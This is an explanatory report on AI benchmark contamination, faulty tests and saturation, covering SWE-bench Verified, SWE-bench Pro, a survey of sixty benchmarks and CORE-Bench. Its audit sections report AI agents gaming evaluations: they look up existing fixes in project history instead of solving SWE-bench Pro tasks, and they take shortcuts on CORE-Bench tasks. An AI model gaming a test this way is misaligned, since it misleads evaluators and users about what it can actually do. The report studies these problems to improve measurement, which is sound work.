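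Filters can also miss exact copies of test questions. Olmo's developers had filtered their data, but one Olmo training set still contained at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. The developers have since corrected the error.

Comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions also fails if the whole test has leaked. Jiang and colleagues tried this on a model trained on every SQuAD question with its answer. The model scored 10.2 on the questions that the overlap rule labelled dirty and 9.9 on those it labelled clean. The rule evidently didn't count the planted copies, so both groups had leaked, and the small difference between their scores didn't reveal that both were inflated.

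### How well memorisation tests work

Researchers without access to the training data can look for memorisation using the probability that a model assigns to a question's text, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K. Some tests average this probability over all tokens, while others, such as Min-K%++, concentrate on the least probable ones. AUC, a common measure of a test's accuracy, is the chance that a leaked question gets a higher memorisation score than one that did not leak. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for MMLU questions in the largest *Hubble* model.

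| Copies in the training data | Average over all tokens | Min-K%++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A question that appeared once is therefore almost impossible to identify, although one copy can raise a score by a point or two.

Testing many questions together makes leaks easier to detect. If memorisation scores follow a normal distribution, an AUC of 0.58 means that one copy raises a question's score by about 0.29 standard deviations. In a comparison of 1,000 leaked questions with 1,000 similar unleaked ones, that shift would be more than six times its standard error. But if only 50 of the 1,000 had leaked, the average shift would be a third of one standard error, too small to detect. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the share of a benchmark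 that a model trained on and the share of leaked questions in the sample an auditor checks. The calculation also needs unleaked questions of the same kind, so the difficulty of building a matching test remains.

*CleanScore* (2026) describes an alternative test that doesn't need a second set of questions. It compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the benchmark, the published order should be no more probable than the others. The test can prove exposure to the benchmark as a whole, but it is poorly suited to detecting single questions scattered through the training data, because their order is lost.

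### Correcting scores with planted questions

In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers add a few test questions to the training data and record which ones. Developers can then use these planted questions to convert a model's memorisation scores on other questions into probabilities that those questions leaked.

Simply dropping the leaked questions may not correct a score. Suppose that 150 hard questions out of 500 leak and a model gets all of them right, though it would otherwise have solved only 40%. It solves 70% of the other 350. Its score is 79%, and dropping the leaked questions gives 70%, but a clean model would have scored 61%. One of the proposed corrections therefore replaces each result with

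p × c + (1 − p) × y,

where p is the probability that the question leaked, c is the estimated chance that a clean model would answer it correctly, and y is 1 if the model got it right and 0 if it did not. The corrected score is the average over all the questions.

In simulations with the *Hubble* models, ten planted questions were enough to calibrate p. Estimating c took much more data. The method still has trouble with questions that appeared only once, because the memorisation tests that p is based on barely detect them. Outsiders can't use it on a finished model, since the developer has to plant the questions before or during training.

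## The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified in 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The benchmark is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI and its main competitors had used to compare their models. OpenAI said that many of the tests were faulty and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Nobody retrains a frontier model without the test questions to measure the effect on its score, so a decision to drop a benchmark has to rest on less direct evidence.

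### How the benchmark works

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change, in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before its programmers resolved the issue, and edits the code. Grading software then runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second group already passed and should still pass, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The edited code has to pass every test in both groups.

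The programmers who made the original fix wrote the hidden tests to check only that fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had filed an issue saying that the library ignored one of its settings. The programmers decided to phase the setting out and display a warning. The hidden test checks the exact wording of that warning, which isn't in the issue, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

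To remove such tasks, OpenAI recruited 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, with three developers for each. It dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3%. It chose 500 of the rest, including as many of the hardest as it could. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from a shift towards easier tasks. OpenAI warned at the time that training data taken from the internet probably already included the tasks.

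The benchmark soon became a standard figure in announcements of new models, and OpenAI used it in its own safety framework to track how well models could work on their own. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes American and Chinese developers competing for small leads on it. Its tasks are fairly modest, though. Brand and Denain, in a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that a human engineer would need less than an hour for most of them, and rated the risk of contamination as high.

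### The 82 faulty tasks

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The task counts below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

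| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests require details that the description doesn't mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| The tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| **Total** | **82** | **59.4%** |

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. A model that writes a good function under another name fails before the tests start. One of the 26 is a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The original change fixed three bugs, but the description covers only one.

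The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. (The Decoder mistakenly reported that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was faulty.) A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was less than 3 percentage points below that.

The true number of faulty tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved. Some of those may have tests that are too lenient, and studying a model's failures won't reveal a test that passes bad code. The audit may also have counted too many faulty tasks. Without a comparison sample of tasks that o3 had solved, it is hard to say how often six engineers looking for faults would find one in any task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, where the organisation publishes its own scores, cites an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, or 25 to 50 tasks.

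### Probing for memorised fixes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` in Django, a framework for building websites, although the parameter wasn't clearly specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

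OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adapt its approach to the replies, while another model rated how much the replies revealed. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

This design can show that a model has seen a task, but it can't measure how much that helped. GPT-5 was given the description, the fix and the tests, so it could have leaked the answer in its questions. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and people reviewed the examples it published. It did not publish how many tasks each model recalled or test a model that couldn't have seen them. It also left out reasoning models and acknowledged that the three models it tested probably differed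 in ability, so the results can't be used to rank the companies.

Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of exposure than others. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the fix for a bug in Django's username check, including the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the task before. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the fix had deleted those lines, so they were in the code that the benchmark gives to the model anyway. GPT-5 had also already explained the purpose of the change in its question. Claude had evidently seen Astropy's code, but the example doesn't establish that it had seen the fix.

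A test with a comparison group gives better evidence. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recall the relevant file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but at most 53% for material outside the benchmark. Some of the gap may only reflect how well known the SWE-bench projects are.

### When the two faults cancel

Faulty tests lower a model's score, while exposure to the fixes during training raises it. Suppose a model could solve 80% of the tasks if every test were fair and it had never seen a fix. It would pass about 334 of the 418 tasks without known faults. If it failed all 82 faulty ones, it would score 66.8%. Remembering enough from training to pass another 66 tasks would bring its score to 80%. The score would be correct only because two errors of about 13 points cancelled, much as dirt on a metal cylinder can offset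 the mass it loses to wear. Repairing the tests without correcting for exposure would make the score too high, and doing the reverse would make it too low.

The faults can also reinforce each other. Once models solve nearly all the sound tasks, they can raise their scores only by solving the faulty ones. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, the surest way to pass is to know the original fix. Exposure to the fixes could therefore affect scores at the top of the leaderboard more than it affects results on the average task.

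Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect of contamination on the benchmark as a whole. They tested whether a model could complete rare snippets of a project's code, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. They then counted a task as contaminated if its fix was still in the project's code at the training data's cutoff date. For most of the leading systems of 2025, this left 174 clean tasks. One system built on Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76.8% of the full set and 70.1% of the clean tasks.

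Task difficulty explains about half of that drop. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean group but only 8% of the full set. If the system had solved tasks of each difficulty at its usual rate, it would have scored 73.4% on the clean group, which leaves about 3 points that could be due to exposure. With 174 tasks, chance could easily produce a difference that small. Wu and colleagues emphasise larger drops on the one-to-four-hour tasks, of more than 20% of the original score. This system solved 14 of the 42 such tasks in the full set and 6 of the 25 in the clean group, so two more successes in the clean group would have almost erased the drop.

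Wu and colleagues also found that the overall drop was 42.5% of the original score for 2023 models but only 5.2% for 2025 models. Newer models probably solve more of the tasks whether or not they have seen the fix, as Zhang and colleagues suspected with GSM8K. By these figures, faulty tests distorted the leading 2025 scores more than exposure did, though an average over all tasks could hide a strong effect of exposure on the 82 faulty ones.

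### Scores above 83.6%

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had averaged 93.9% over five runs, or about 469 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 of the tasks faulty, so even if the model solved all 418 others, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, scored 87.6% according to the news site Noqta, so it must have passed at least 20 of them.

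Scores this high don't prove that the models had memorised fixes. OpenAI had called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so 83.6% was not a strict upper limit. A strong model might guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions, or notice the neighbouring bugs and fix those too. Some of the 82 tasks may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought. Still, few people expected such a score. In an online discussion, *Claude Mythos system card preview*, an analyst said they had never published their own work with the benchmark because it had seemed clear that scores would level off well below 100%.

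Anthropic checked for memorisation by having a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate how likely it was that the solution came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. It then dropped every task on which any compared model's solution looked suspicious. At the standard setting, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions. The new model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points on any version, from an initial 13.1 points on Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, although the results were consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder tasks.

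The check is good evidence that the new model was better than the old one, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score. A model that remembered only the name `get_annotation` and wrote the rest itself would pass the Pylint task without looking suspicious. Anthropic's document mentions OpenAI's concerns about memorisation but not OpenAI's findings about the tests. It still describes each of the 500 problems as "verified by human engineers as solvable".

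### Who kept using it

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores, with the same kind of check for memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another programming benchmark, notes that the headline figures in the Opus 4.7 release notes also excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results for 484 of the tasks, leaving out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI had similarly tested GPT-5 on only 477 tasks, and Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. These omissions probably have little effect on scores. Epoch AI's change of test setup in February 2026 had a larger effect. Epoch AI gave the models better tools and higher token limits, which significantly raised the same models' scores on the same tasks. Its main graph now shows only results from the new setup.

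The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives the saturation of SWE-bench Verified as the reason.

### The evidence for switching to SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI made SWE-bench Pro, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination first among the problems the benchmark was meant to solve. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale AI published 731 of them and kept others private. The tasks are longer than those in Verified and cover more programming languages. Like Verified's tasks, they come from the history of real projects, but Scale AI had experts rewrite each description and add a list of requirements.

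When OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, its published evidence concerned only exposure. It had applied its questioning method to SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and weaker signs of memorisation, and no model could recite a complete fix. It had not published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of its case against SWE-bench Verified. Its announcement also did not compare the same models' scores on both benchmarks.

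Such a comparison was possible within two months, from the scores that Anthropic and Noqta reported in April.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, except for the last two, whose scores are too close to separate. The four models' scores span 24 points on SWE-bench Pro, instead of 13. But four models, three of them from one company, are a small sample.

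A longer list would not have settled the matter either. Both benchmarks use public code and hidden tests written for one particular fix, so their results can agree even when both have the same faults. The closest equivalent to the metrologists' second method would be a benchmark whose tasks and tests people wrote from scratch.

### Audits of the successor

In late May 2026, a startup called Datacurve published DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, along with an audit of SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes the audit's method. Datacurve picked 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model setups three times on each, and used a language model to judge whether the solutions worked. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve rounds these figures to 8% and 25%.

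VentureBeat reports that about a third of the verdicts were wrong, which is true only if both percentages are shares of all the runs. If 24% is the share of correct solutions that failed, the overall error rate can't be above 24%. The estimate is also rough, because the 900 runs covered only 30 tasks and a faulty test affects every run on its task. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, and its judge found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% in the company's own benchmark.

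The audit also found that models could cheat on SWE-bench Pro, because it gave them each project's full history, including the later change that contained the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the solution in more than 12% of the runs, which accounted for about 25% and 18% of their successes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. If 18% of Opus 4.7's reported score came from lookups, almost 12 of its 64.3 points would be in doubt. That is more than its lead over GPT-5.4, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* puts at less than 7 points, but Anthropic may have closed the loophole in its own runs. On DeepSWE, which leaves out the later history, GPT-5.4 scored 56% and Opus 4.7 scored 54%, too small a difference to matter with 113 tasks.

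A model that looks up a fix might have solved the problem without it. *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor removed the project history and cut off internet access, the model's score fell by 14 points. If the model had needed every one of those lookups, a score of, say, 60% would have fallen by about 38 points.

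OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July, four and a half months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and they judged 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

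Some of these faults, such as lenient tests, don't lower scores. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding those tasks, about 23 to 25% of the benchmark had faults that could make a good solution fail, so a model that failed all of the affected tasks could reach 75 to 77%. The best score was already above that, as it was on Verified after Mythos Preview. The audit's automatic filter covered the whole public set, but this audit also lacked a comparison group because the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, 87% of which they judged broken.

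OpenAI did not name another successor. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents in June. The change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the ranking.

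*Auditing DeepSWE* reports that one of DeepSWE's reference solutions fails the benchmark's own test. The paper's originality check found no sign of copying, but covered only one of the 113 tasks.

Developers also went on reporting SWE-bench Pro scores. In mid-September the software company Morph listed a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. The best result in Scale AI's standard setup was 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. These are different models, so the gap doesn't show how much the setup matters. The setup seems to have mattered little for GPT-5.4, since Scale AI measured 59.1% and Anthropic's table lists 57.7%.

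## Saturated benchmarks: a survey of sixty and the case of CORE-Bench

Developers also abandon benchmarks with no known leaks because the best models' scores have become too close to compare. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this problem is among 60 benchmarks and looked for features associated with it.

The survey started with 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. A search of highly cited papers added two more, and further searches filled gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, size, languages and known faults. Requiring five reports probably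 excluded benchmarks that developers gave up on quickly, some of which may have saturated fastest.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, they call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still get different scores on it later.

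Their index uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅. For a test of n questions, they take the standard error of the gap to be

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n),

and the index is

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²).

The saturation measure equals 1 when the top five scores are the same and approaches 0 as they spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

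The usual formula divides by n, not √n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but the choice has a large effect on the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from the MATH test, the best score is 99.2% and the fifth best is 98.2%. Their formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92, in the "very high" band. Dividing by n gives 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, in the "low" band, even though the gap between the scores would still not be significant at the 95% level. When they tried dividing by n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

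The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the limit, because it uses the best score to date as the limit. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnated, but it still counts towards their total.

### Age, authorship and other features

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues refer to five hypotheses about the causes but list six.

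| Expected to saturate faster | Number compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public tests than private ones | 56 and 4 | No clear difference |
| English-only tests than multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | Higher rate, but the English tests were 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid tests than human-written ones | Not stated | Synthetic tests had low saturation, but most were recent |
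| Tests with fixed answer options than open-ended ones | 28 and 31 | No clear difference |
| Older and more popular tests than newer, less used ones | All 60 | Slight rise with age, no clear link with citations after allowing for age |
| Tests built from templates than free-form ones | 14 and 46 | No clear difference |

The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 43% among those less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the features together, age and test size had the most consistent effects, and larger tests were less saturated. Part of the size effect comes from the formula for the index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

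Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Two of them, ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated despite years of use. The difference is plausible because experts can write harder questions, but Akhtar and colleagues report no significance test for it. Two-thirds of all the benchmarks had documented faults, such as contamination or wrong answers. The faulty benchmarks were saturated more often, but they were also about 20 months older than the rest.

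### Why four private tests settle little

In slides with the same title as the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list private test sets first among the things that do not prevent saturation. The evidence for this is thin because only four of the benchmarks were private. If privacy made no difference, all four would still have about a 6% chance of being among the 31 less saturated benchmarks, so a simple count couldn't have shown a protective effect at the usual 5% level, however strong the effect was. Akhtar and colleagues compared index values, which carry more information than a count, but they had only four values for private benchmarks.

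The study is also observational. Benchmarks were not made private at random, so the private ones may differ from the others in difficulty or in how hard developers have worked on them.

Even a convincing result would not show that contamination is harmless. Contamination raises a model's score above its true ability, while saturation means that the top scores are too close together. A private test that every leading model passes is saturated, but its scores can still be accurate. A leak can make a benchmark look less saturated. If five equally able models each score 80% on 500 questions, the index is 1. If one of them has memorised the answers to 150 questions, it scores 86% and the index falls to 0.75.

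### Mastery, faulty items and too few questions

Top scores can level off because models have mastered the task, because the questions they still miss are faulty, or because the test has too few questions to show which model is better. In this invented example, two models take three tests of 100 questions. Experts check every question that either model missed, then write 1,000 new ones of the same kind.

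| | Mastery | Faulty items | Too few questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of models A and B | 100% and 99% | 92% and 92% | 80% and 76% |
| Faulty questions among those missed | 0 of 1 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 32 |
| Scores without the faulty questions | 100% and 99% | 98.9% and 98.9% | 80% and 76% |
| Scores on the 1,000 new questions | 99.7% and 99.6% | 98.9% and 98.8% | 80% and 76% |

Only the new questions establish mastery, though a model that fails 3% of them still has about a 5% chance of getting 100 out of 100. When questions are faulty, both models miss the same ones, and their scores jump once the experts remove them. In the last column, the questions are sound and the models' mistakes are real. Model A correctly answers 12 of the original questions that model B misses, and model B correctly answers 8 that model A misses, so the standard error of their 4-point gap is about 4.5 points.

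Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ at the 95% level:

N = (2.80 σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' results on a question. Here σ is 0.445 and δ is 0.04, so N is about 970.

Large benchmarks can also be too small for the comparisons people make. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it was too small to detect four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number to six. When writing more questions is too expensive, repeated runs can help, because part of the noise comes from randomness in the models' answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which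 averaging over runs cuts the smallest detectable gap from 8 points to between 2 and 4.

Faulty items can keep scores far below 90%. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in a study of six physics benchmarks. PHYBench's automatic grader gave no credit for a correct answer written in a different algebraic form. Physicists repaired 29 of the 50 condensed-matter problems in CMT-Benchmark and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

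Their result for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, is less certain. The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the new figure covers only 116 of the 202 questions. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Dropping 86 questions that a model always misses would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%, even if all 86 were sound. The increase therefore depends on the physicists' judgement of each question.

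People can also make the opposite mistake and blame faulty items for a model's real failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from 15 benchmarks that researchers generally regarded as saturated. They gave each question to several models and inspected those that at least one got wrong. This method misses a faulty question if every model gives the answer in the key.

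One team cleaned several benchmarks, removing 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K and correcting the answer to one. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model the team tested got everything right. Several leading models of early 2025 failed a question about what "got full of ink" when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Researchers had stopped using these benchmarks at scores of about 95% without finding out what the other 5% consisted of.

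### CORE-Bench after its accuracy levelled off

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) continues the study of CORE-Bench after its scores had reached this stage. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a published paper's results by running its code. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and use other tools. The hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, has 45 tasks and gives the agent the code, data and a readme file, but no further instructions. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that scored close to the maximum after a few grading errors were corrected by hand.

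Nadgir and colleagues used a language model to flag suspicious steps in the agents' logs, then checked them by hand. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had some fault. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colours without running the paper's code. Earlier agents had often failed while installing software and never got far enough to reveal such faults. Nadgir and colleagues reviewed successful runs as well as failures, whereas OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that its model often failed.

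The team removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make v1.1, which has 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38. To confirm that accuracy had saturated, Nadgir and colleagues used the standard error from Akhtar and colleagues' index. With 39 tasks this is a very weak test, because any score above about 62% counts as indistinguishable from 100%. With the usual formula, the limit would be about 91%.

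A score of 38 out of 39 also has a 95% interval from 86.8% to 99.5%, so the leading agents may have mastered this kind of task or may still fail about one in eight. The team's other new test has only 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics, and is even less able to show whether the agents do worse outside the original fields. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100% on it, a range of three tasks.

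### Cost, reliability and scaffolds

The benchmark was more informative about other differences between agents. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so users couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

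The scaffold sometimes mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 at its medium setting scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark team's own scaffold. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code, so neither type of scaffold was better for every model. Equal scores could also come from different failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

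These comparisons were not fully controlled, because CORE-Agent had five hours for each task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.6 computed the right answer but ran out of time before reporting it. The version of a scaffold could also matter, as GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with an older version of Codex CLI than with a newer one.

The team also tested how much an agent helps a person. Five of the authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, making 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. Five attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit and none with GPT-5.4 did, so the real difference was probably larger. The participants knew when they had an agent and were studying its benefits themselves, which could have influenced their effort. The experiment measured time and didn't establish whether the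 reproductions were correct.

### The case against automatic replacement

Nadgir and colleagues object to what they call "retire-and-replace", the habit of swapping a benchmark for a harder one as soon as its top scores level off. They accept that this may suit developers who compete on accuracy. But people choosing an agent for real work also need to know what it costs, how consistent it is and whether it saves them time, and a harder test scored only on accuracy doesn't measure these.

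Their strongest evidence is the audit of the tasks. Capable agents exposed faults that weaker ones had never reached, so moving straight to a harder benchmark would have left those faults undiscovered and perhaps repeated them in the new one. Costs are also easier to compare when agents are equally accurate, since the cheaper agent isn't simply solving fewer tasks.

The other findings depend less on keeping the old benchmark. The experiment with people didn't use its tasks, and researchers could also measure cost and reliability on a harder benchmark. Keeping CORE-Bench useful also required changing two-thirds of its tasks. The repaired version still can't show whether a future agent is more accurate than one that already solves all 39 tasks, so measuring further progress will require more tasks or harder ones. Akhtar and colleagues want benchmark makers to plan for this from the start by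 setting rules for revision, expansion and retirement.

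## Agreement criteria for retiring a benchmark

AI researchers have published frameworks for deciding when to stop trusting a benchmark. These frameworks offer much less guidance on how closely a replacement should agree with the old test, although testing agencies have long had methods for comparing scores on different exams.

### Published rules for retirement

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria for design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. Retirement, the last stage of the paper's benchmark life cycle, comes when a benchmark saturates, its task stops mattering or something better appears. The developers should then tell users, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark "retired" wherever its results appear. Reuel and colleagues did not score this stage because most of the benchmarks were still in use and nobody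 could predict whether their developers would follow the advice.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) lists seven grounds for dropping a benchmark: saturation, contamination, unbalanced data, wrong labels, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and words whose meaning has changed. Some faults call only for partial deprecation. For example, if questions have leaked, the developers can remove them and keep the rest, but an obsolete task usually means dropping the whole test. Whoever makes the decision should publish a report with the reasons, a timetable, advice on reading old results and any alternatives. A government agency could do this for a benchmark that its developers have abandoned, and the developers could appeal.

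San Joaquin and colleagues leave numerical thresholds out of scope and want the criteria to develop through precedent, like case law. The report they propose must name an alternative if one exists, but nobody has to show that the alternative is sound or agrees with the old test. A partly fictional sample report in the paper illustrates the risk of this. It retires the faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench, effective November 2025, and sends users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark three months later.

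Epoch AI had to use its own rule when it repaired FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026 it posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The first version is still available.

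Epoch AI also combines scores from many benchmarks in an index, and some models had scores only on the old version of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, only the new score counts if a model has scores on both versions. If it has only an old score, Epoch AI divides that score by the share of problems that were sound. This share was 57% for the easiest three of FrontierMath's four tiers, so an old score of 40% counts as 70%. The correction assumes that models fail every faulty problem, but the scores above 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified suggest that this isn't always true.

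Epoch AI's rule sets no minimum level of agreement for the new version. It also excludes from the calculation the old scores of models that took both versions, although these are the most direct evidence of how the two compare. There is a good reason not to count both scores, since 203 of the problems did not change and the scores are therefore far from independent. But Epoch AI could have used the paired scores to check its correction.

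### Rank correlation and linear equating

The simplest comparison between two benchmarks is whether they put models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

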